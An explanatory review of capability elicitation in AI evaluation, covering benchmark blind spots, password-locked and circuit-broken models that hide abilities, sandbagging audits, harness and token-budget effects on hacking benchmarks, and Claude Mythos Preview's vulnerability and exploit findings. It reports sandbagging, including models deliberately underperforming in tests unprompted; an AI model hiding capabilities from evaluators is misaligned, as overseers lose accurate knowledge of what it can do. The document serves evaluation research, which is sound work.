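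Factor analysis also tends to discard this kind of evidence. It separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to one of them, so a real ability that affects only one benchmark is left in the same remainder as random error. The ADeLe Team adds that an ability explains little of the variation between models, and does not emerge as a factor, if most models in a generation have it or most lack it. An ability that only the newest model has is an extreme case of the second kind. In earlier work, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, and Ilic found one. The team attributes these conflicting results to changing sets of models and a narrow choice of benchmarks.

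The choice of benchmarks affects what a general score measures. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine results into one number, included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add some to build a cyber-specific index, and it reports that Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend on that index. It also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

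### Using predictions to decide where to look

Defenders of fixed suites can reply that large outliers may be few. Epoch's components after the second were no larger than noise, and the most durable residual, Claude's strength at coding, is in a field where Anthropic has concentrated. If most outliers occur in fields where developers are investing, evaluators can add a specialised suite for each of those fields. This reply is reasonable for abilities that developers pursue deliberately but weaker for accidental ones, because the evidence that outliers are rare comes from subjects that somebody had already thought to test.

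Evaluators can use the predictions to direct expert probing. If a profile raised an expert's chance of choosing a relevant task from 10% to 20%, the expert would exceed the 19% needed to beat the 20-attempt suite in the earlier example.

The ratings can show which demands existing tests neglect. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their 20 benchmarks made no demand on spatial reasoning or on understanding other minds, so experts could start there. Reasoning models are known mainly for mathematics and coding, but the profiles showed that they also did much better than other models at understanding other minds. An average score would have hidden this result, though it needs checking because only about 300 questions tested it.

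Evaluators could also look for successes that the classifier considered unlikely. If it gives the model a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, the model should solve about 50. The classifier's probabilities were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Before allowing for chance, anything from 40 to 60 successes would therefore be unremarkable on familiar tasks, and anything from 10 to 90 on new benchmarks. If the model solved 150, which is outside both ranges, an expert should read those answers to see what they have in common.

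Both approaches depend on what the ratings cover. ADeLe's first version covers only text and includes few tasks that require a model to act and adapt, so it provides little evidence about what an agent can do with tools. The newest models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ADeLe Team says that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. An expert who probed only for abilities the profile suggested would miss any that depend on a tool, a longer attempt or a skill outside the 18 dimensions, so part of the expert's budget should go to abilities the profile does not cover.

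## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

When an expert probes a model for an ability and finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model lacks the ability or the expert missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by hiding an ability in a model behind a key and then trying to recover it without the key. Because they hold the key, they know what the model can do and can check any test's result against that. Such a model is the kind of positive control that Kaur wants laboratories to report on.

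Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because they knew of only a few natural cases to study. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses one if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so if the task is translating French words, it can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability the model possesses is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works.

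### Locking an ability behind a password

The researchers hid abilities by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when it did not. Most of the prompts without the password contained a different, irrelevant sentence, so the model learned to respond only to the right one. On an ordinary coding benchmark, the model would then score roughly the same as Pythia-1B.

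They did the same for competition mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Then they tried to recover each ability without the password, mostly by fine-tuning the locked model on demonstrations of good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred. An MMLU demonstration is only a choice among four letters, so it carries at most two bits of information, far less than a page of working code.

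The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the tests could have underestimated what Claude 3 could do. The same problem would arise whenever a model is better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations.

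Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never solved a problem, leaving few successes to reward. If the locked model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 would have only a 6% chance of containing a success, so reinforcement learning, like a fixed suite, can miss a rare ability.

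Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But those demonstrations came from subjects that the researchers had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on tasks where it was already performing at full ability did not recover the abilities it was hiding on other tasks. A tester who doesn't know which ability is hidden may therefore have no suitable demonstrations.

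### The Elicitation Game and its successors

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) used this design to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They also made a lock that was harder to break by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model to divert its internal activity whenever the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering failed. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

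Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how people did it. They compare a model's internal activity with and without the password and take the average difference as a direction. Ordinary steering pushes the activity some distance along that direction, while their method, reference-grafting, sets it to the exact position it has when the password is present. In one model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activity was about 60% of the way to that position, then rose steeply. An intervention that stopped halfway would have seemed to show that the model had no hidden capability.

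They tested this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. They measured recovery as a share of the gap between accuracy without the password and accuracy with it, so a model that scored 5% locked, 95% unlocked and 50% after elicitation would have recovered half. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding random noise to the model's weights recovered at most 3%. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

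These figures overstate how well grafting would work in practice, because the researchers used the password to find the position to copy. When they obtained the reference without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Fine-tuning requires correct answers but not the password, so an outside evaluator is more likely to be able to use it.

The gap for the largest model was 98 percentage points, so it would have scored at most 2% on an ordinary test. Guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, and a model can hardly score that far below chance without knowing which answers to avoid, so an attentive evaluator would have become suspicious. A lock that imitates a weaker model, as Greenblatt's did, does not produce such a suspiciously low score.

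Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also used the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, and their own method trains small adjustments to selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each kind of elicitation, for the base model and the version trained to follow instructions.

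| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
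| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked better than either kind of fine-tuning. This may be partly because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations, given how many Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. For the small add-on on the locked base model, the standard deviation over five runs was 12 points, so an evaluator who trained the model only once could have badly underestimated it.

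Prompting is just as erratic. Niyigaba and colleagues also hid abilities by instructing models to answer wrongly. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning a small add-on instead brought Qwen to 57% and Mistral to 65%. The two methods rank the models in opposite orders, so it makes sense to try several methods and keep the best result for each model.

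Capabilities hidden by circuit-breaking were the hardest to recover. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, which still scored within four points of their original accuracy when given the password. Without it, grafting recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. This is the clearest false negative in these studies, because the models certainly had the ability, yet methods that had worked almost perfectly on other models failed to recover most of it.

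The same experiments produced a false positive. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, as it would need to for anyone to use the hidden knowledge, much of the text was incoherent and the share fell to 35%.

Taylor and colleagues came closest to testing expert probing. One team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability, and another team had to say which ones. The second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one model correctly. It missed a model that was hiding an ability and wrongly flagged the three that were not. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model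 that was hiding an ability. Five models and one team are too few to give a dependable error rate, but the experiment shows that skilled people who know roughly what they are looking for can still miss it if they only prompt and observe the models.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

If a model fails a test but passes after extra training, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. When researchers have hidden an ability behind a password, they can use the password to confirm that the model already had it, but evaluators of ordinary models can't make this check.

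Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to tell eliciting a capability from creating one, but report no experiments. They call the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They argue that learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either, contrary to the common view that the first only draws out old abilities while the second produces new ones.

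Their argument rests on a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original probability of an answer, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to p₀ × exp(R/β). Suppose a right answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one, the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. A benchmark would show a sudden leap, although the model could already produce the right answer before training. If p₀ were zero, the new probability would also be zero, whatever the reward.

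Language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask whether a behaviour can be reached in practice. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, and others appear only when someone samples many answers. A third kind depends on a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes, so reaching it takes search, tools or feedback along the way. A fourth kind requires new information. Li and Liu count training as creation when it brings behaviours of the last two kinds within reach.

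As a working criterion, extra training reveals an ability if the model could do the task before that training, more often than chance, within a stated number of attempts and with prompts that don't contain the solution. The comparison with chance matters most on multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing at random will eventually give the right letter if sampled enough times.

If a model succeeds at a task before training, it already had the ability, but a failure doesn't show that training created it. Without its password, a well-locked model may give no correct answers in thousands of attempts, even though it was built to have the ability. After such a failure, evaluators can ask whether the intervention carried enough information to teach the task. One demonstration, for example, cannot teach a model to program. Grafting is even stronger evidence, because it makes the same change to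 the model's activity for every question and so cannot supply individual answers. Le and colleagues derived the change from school science questions, and it still recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology.

Running the same training on a comparison model also helps, but in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing. Perhaps those models had been misreading the test's format, a mistake that one example could correct. A rise in score therefore shows that the earlier test understated what the model could do with very little help, but doesn't prove that anyone hid an ability.

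The distinction matters less for a release decision when the public can download the model's weights. Outsiders can then do the extra training themselves, and if that training takes few resources, it belongs among the feasible setups that define a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability is narrower because it deals with what prompts can draw out, which is closer to the situation of a user who can reach the model only through a company's service.

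### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

Planted abilities are probably unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks especially well when the password was present, so the strong behaviour was easy to bring out. On two of the four main tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when they trained the locked model on the weak model's poor answers, which suggests that almost any further training weakened the lock a little. Very small models trained with a password from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those given one later, though the number remained small.

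In other respects, abilities hidden on purpose may be harder to recover than ones a benchmark misses by accident. Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit-breaking to their password locks to make them resist elicitation, whereas nothing protects an ability that a model fails to show because a question is badly worded. Models have also underperformed on purpose in controlled tests without being told to, and nobody knows whether abilities hidden that way would be easier or harder to recover. Success against one kind of concealment is weak evidence about another, because Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models instructed to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from models fine-tuned to do so, even on the same questions.

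The planted abilities are also easier to find than most rare abilities, because the models usually succeed once they are given the right key. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an ability that works once in a thousand attempts even under the best setup. The testers also knew which tasks to try, or had a short list of them. In the worked example of the 1,000-task suite, the expert's advantage depended on choosing a relevant task, and none of these experiments measures how often experts do that. Their recovery rates apply only after someone has chosen a relevant task, so they are most informative about an ability whose tasks are already in the suite but which the suite's usual prompts fail to bring out. Evaluators can study that case without planting a lock, by measuring how far the score on an existing benchmark rises with better harnesses and larger budgets.

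## The same benchmarks run with more effort

In 2024, security researchers reran two hacking benchmarks on which language models had scored poorly. Scores rose so much that the first results look like false negatives, even though nobody had hidden an ability in these models. The suites contained the right tasks, but a poor test setup had held the models back.

### Two hacking benchmarks rerun

CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in 2024, includes tests in which a model must write an input that makes a small C++ program misuse its memory. The best average scores in Meta's paper were 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, where too much input overwrites neighbouring memory, and 0.24 on a second set, advanced memory corruption. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

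Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model an entire source file and allowed it to reply only with an answer, with no reasoning. A human researcher would try an input, watch what the program did and try again. Naptime, the harness Glazunov and Brand built, let models work the same way, with a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and a program checked the result, so the researchers could run 20 separate attempts and count any success. The table gives scores on the buffer overflow tests.

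| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt with the harness did far better than 20 without it. All the successes with the original prompt were partial solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the harness, perhaps because smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence. But the prompt also held the smaller models back because it didn't state that they had to exploit a vulnerability. When the researchers added one sentence stating this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

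On advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with 20 attempts. The logs showed that some of the programs could be crashed in an easy way that Meta had not intended. With that flaw removed, the model scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 attempts without the harness. The rerun therefore corrected a false negative and uncovered a source of false positives in the same tests.

The second benchmark, InterCode-CTF, has 100 puzzles from a hacking practice site for high-school students. In each, the model must find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 study. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) started from a similar setup. The agent had ten actions per puzzle and saw only its last five actions, with each output cut off after 500 characters. In the logs, agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they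 could submit it.

The researchers gave the agent its full history, longer outputs and more turns. They installed the software it had been trying to use and made it give its commands in a fixed format. They also had the model write its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct, and added a planning step.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the result as a rise from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. It attributes both figures to GPT-4o, but the 40% came from GPT-4. The two percentages also cover different sets of puzzles, because Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 that relied on unavailable websites, required vision or had a wrong answer. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o on the remaining 85 puzzles. With the initial setup, it solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With the improved setup, it solved 79 in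 five attempts, including at least 36 that it had not solved in ten attempts with the initial setup.

Several changes contributed to the improvement. The researchers took their best agent, which used a second model for planning and solved 81 puzzles, and undid one change at a time. Each reversal reduced the total by two to eight puzzles, and the fixed command format mattered most.

Some of the success may have come from memorisation. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, although seven of those may have been easy. In another puzzle, the agent used a web address from a different puzzle. Even if GPT-4o had memorised all nine flags, it would still have solved 70 puzzles. The check can't rule out that the model had memorised how to solve some puzzles but not their flags.

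Underestimates like these have continued. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly used better harnesses to show more hacking ability in some models than developers had measured before release.

### Opening the work to competitors

If one team's assumptions can lower a score this much, teams with other assumptions might raise it. Petrov and Volkov tested this by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents in March 2025.

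The first competition had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered AI teams a prize pool of $7,500. The organisers aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent, built for the InterCode work, would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the competition solved 19. The best agent came 20th, in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov's headline figure of top 5% is based on all 403 registered teams, including those that solved nothing.

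The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and harder. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, in the top 21% of the roughly 4,000 teams that solved anything and about the top 10% of all registered teams. The organisers' own three agents solved five, three and two challenges. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to connect to another machine, and the organisers hadn't designed their harness for that. If they had tested only their own agents, they would have concluded that AI agents could solve at most five of the challenges.

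This is the clearest benefit of competition over in-house work, and it fits the earlier point that testers with different backgrounds are less likely to miss the same things. Competitions also let researchers compare AI with large numbers of people on the same tasks. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse results that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour.

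The prize money understates the method's cost. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, so even the entire $7,500 would have paid them only $15 an hour. Recruitment was also unreliable. None of the nine startups that the organisers invited took part, although CAI's developers, also a startup, approached the organisers independently. Only two AI teams entered the second competition. The organisers also didn't give an in-house team the same time and models, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from competition itself.

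### Whether specialised harnesses still help

In the first competition, 500 hours of work on a harness made very little difference. One entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and also solved 19 challenges, as did the organisers' copy of Claude Code with only a prompt for hacking puzzles. Nearly all the leading agents reached the top of the scale, so the competition could not show whether CAI's harness had an advantage on harder problems. Its lead in Cyber Apocalypse suggests that it did, or at least that it could connect to other machines.

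METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, had a longer time horizon than in METR's default harnesses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. One of the default harnesses, ReAct, only lets the model act, see the result and repeat. The other adds an adviser that the model consults before every action.

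That agrees with *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the harness hardly affected the score, but not with the larger gains that Zhang and colleagues collected. The results probably differ because the default harness matters more than the specialised one. If the default already has the tools, memory and time that the tasks require, a specialised harness adds little. CyberSecEval 2's original setup had none of these. A null result from a good default on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether the same default would suit a chemistry task or a simulated company network.

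More elaborate methods do not always score higher. Turtayev and colleagues tried a method that explores several lines of attack in parallel and keeps the most promising, but it solved no more puzzles than their simpler ReAct agent with a plan. The ReAct agent also beat an earlier system with specialised interactive tools, which had solved 72 of the 100 puzzles, though the tasks and attempts differed between the two evaluations.

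### Larger token budgets

The attempt budget has been a more persistent cause of underestimates than the harness. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from some of their private hacking tasks, run with much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models needed a limit of 50 million tokens, rather than 10 million, to solve about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

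An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 per model, which is affordable for an institute deciding whether a model is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, and that a best-case test can use smaller ones. A small sample is enough to find an ability that appears reliably once the budget is large enough, but not one that still takes thousands of attempts at about $10 each.

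*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test beyond hacking, with six models run on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. It also included AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests. Models received 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five benchmarks, whereas a typical published limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, is 64,000 tokens. Models could submit up to 999 answers. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

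In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. This is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but not for unsolved scientific questions, which have no answer key. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also ran every model without feedback. They excluded multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with feedback could have tried each option in turn. Feedback helped most on that exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, so a user who could not check the answers would not get all of the improvement on those two benchmarks.

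Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (a set of hard mathematics problems) and TerminalBench kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when the model can test its own work, for example by running code. It also notes that METR's results cast doubt on whether the gains continue at high budgets for all programming tasks.

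AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, across hacking and programming tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. A fixed token limit that gives short tasks a full attempt will therefore cut off the longest ones, which test many of the abilities evaluators most want to know about.

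One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier study of seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to raise the budget.

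The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimated that the leading models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Although newer models did better on average, they did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

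AISI still has a reason to keep the 2.5-million limit for some purposes, because it found that without the limit, models succeed at so many of its tasks that nobody can calculate a time horizon. The low limit allows comparisons between models but understates what each one can do. Raising the budget also becomes inefficient eventually, because it prolongs attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. To find that point, AISI and Irregular divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because the model starts to solve tasks, and then rises again.

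### Counting the best of many answers

Evaluators can also sample many answers from many models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. They report that standard benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but that figure measures a reduction in errors.

On each benchmark, the researchers compare the single model with the highest average accuracy to a procedure that counts a question as solved if any of the 210 answers is right. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, accuracy rises from 79.1% to 93.9%, which reduces the error rate by about 71%. The average reduction in error rate across the 16 benchmarks is 82%.

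This average gives nearly saturated benchmarks as much weight as hard ones. On one set of Python tasks, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in the error rate. Average accuracy over all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, so the average error rate fell by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%.

The calculation also assumes a judge that always picks the right answer and costs nothing. That is nearly true for a programming task with good automatic tests. It makes little sense for GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, where random guessing would find the right option within ten tries 94% of the time. The answers themselves also became more expensive, with the average cost per question rising from $0.17 to $9.34, although Fowler and colleagues expect that a less wasteful procedure could achieve the same gains for much less.

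A second figure, a 54% reduction in errors, requires no such judge. It is the reduction you would get if someone knew in advance which model was most likely to answer each question correctly and asked that model once. Estimating this from a limited number of tries biases the figure upward. Suppose all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If each tried ten times, the highest score would average nearly 80%, and a researcher who took that score as the model's accuracy would overestimate it.

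The bias shrinks as the number of tries grows. Fowler and colleagues calculate the uncorrected accuracy for different numbers of tries, fit a curve and use it to estimate the accuracy with unlimited tries. They check this estimate against a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each AI model's aptitude for the question's topic. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the correction lowers accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%, but the average over all benchmarks falls only from 89.4% to 88.8%. The method is somewhat unreliable with so few tries, since their simulations suggest that the bias follows a simple pattern only after about 50. The 82% doesn't need the correction because it is meant to count lucky answers.

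Both percentages describe a pool of 21 models, so neither is an elicitation gap for any one model. Pooling models is closer to the situation of an attacker who can use every model on the market than to that of an institute testing a single new one.

The same data help answer whether repeating a task is useful, which the worked example of the 1,000-task suite left open. Fowler and colleagues scored each model's consistency, from 0% if every question were a coin toss to 100% if the model always solved or always failed each one. The average was 83%, which is closer to the consistent extreme, where repetition adds little. But a model that solved every question 1% of the time would score 98%, so the measure can't distinguish questions a model never solves from those it solves rarely.

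### What published results leave out

A reader can allow for a weak harness or a small budget only if the researchers describe them. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning setting reported that setting, and few full texts did. Companies often update models, but only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

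The models were often out of date as well. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For most papers, the test date was an estimate. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it can't show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better setup.

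McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol covers earlier steps. Researchers must choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of any training data and fix glaring failures before they draw conclusions. They must also share the techniques that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

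The institute also matches elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A run limited to 2.5 million tokens could fairly test what an amateur would get from a model, but a test representing a well-funded group would need the larger budget and probably more than one harness.

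## A case in software security: Claude Mythos Preview

Larger budgets and better harnesses reveal more only when a benchmark has tasks hard enough to need them, and by the spring of 2026 many hacking benchmarks had no such tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored near the top of most of them, so the company's security specialists turned to searching real software. Their findings led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to selected companies and open-source projects so they could repair their software before similar models became common.

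One of Anthropic's own fixed tests also showed the jump, so this case supports expert probing less clearly than it first appears to. The size of the jump also depends on the skill. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits, and the evidence for a jump is much stronger for exploits.

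### The search for unknown flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the change of method to saturation and contamination. When they asked the model to exploit some known flaws in the Linux kernel, it occasionally drew on other people's published walkthroughs. A model cannot have memorised a zero-day, which is a flaw that nobody has yet reported.

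Their search was only partly open-ended, because they chose targets freely but scored the results almost automatically. They gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and, in one paragraph, essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and the files that the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs came first. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. The specialists chose the software and arranged for serious findings to be checked, but almost never intervened in between. They focused on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm that these errors are real.

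A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Most of the thousand runs concentrated on files that did not contain the flaw, so one success does not mean that the elicitation rate was one in a thousand. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that both human reviewers and automated testing had missed.

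Outsiders could check little of this at first. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld details of the rest. For some of these, it published digital fingerprints of its documents, which will let readers confirm later that the company had the documents in April. Anthropic also hired professional reviewers, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The company's estimate that it had thousands of serious flaws assumes that reviewers would agree with the model as often on the remaining reports, although it sends them the most severe reports first.

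### The jump in building exploits

Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They then reran the exercise as a benchmark for Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and came close in 29 more cases.

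Carlini and colleagues don't give exact numbers of attempts, so readers can't convert these counts into success rates. But chance cannot explain the difference unless Mythos Preview had vastly more attempts. The test environment left out some of the browser's defences, including the process sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

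Anthropic also had a fixed test that showed the jump. It regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing programme, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

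The model got this result without a specialist steering it, which is the best evidence in this case against the claim that only expert probing finds new abilities. The scoring mattered a great deal, because counting crashes of any kind would have shown a rise from just under 4% of entry points to about 9%, which might have passed for ordinary progress. At tier 5, the count rose from zero to ten.

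The size of the test also mattered. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is about 1 in 700, so a random sample of 100 entry points would have had an 87% chance of missing the ability. For the older models, zero successes in 7,000 runs gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 1 in 2,300 by the rule of three, well below the rate for Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they first noticed the ability through this test or the open-ended search, so the discovery can't be credited to either. They say they did not train the model specifically for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the ability was accidental, the kind that designers of specialised suites are least likely to anticipate.

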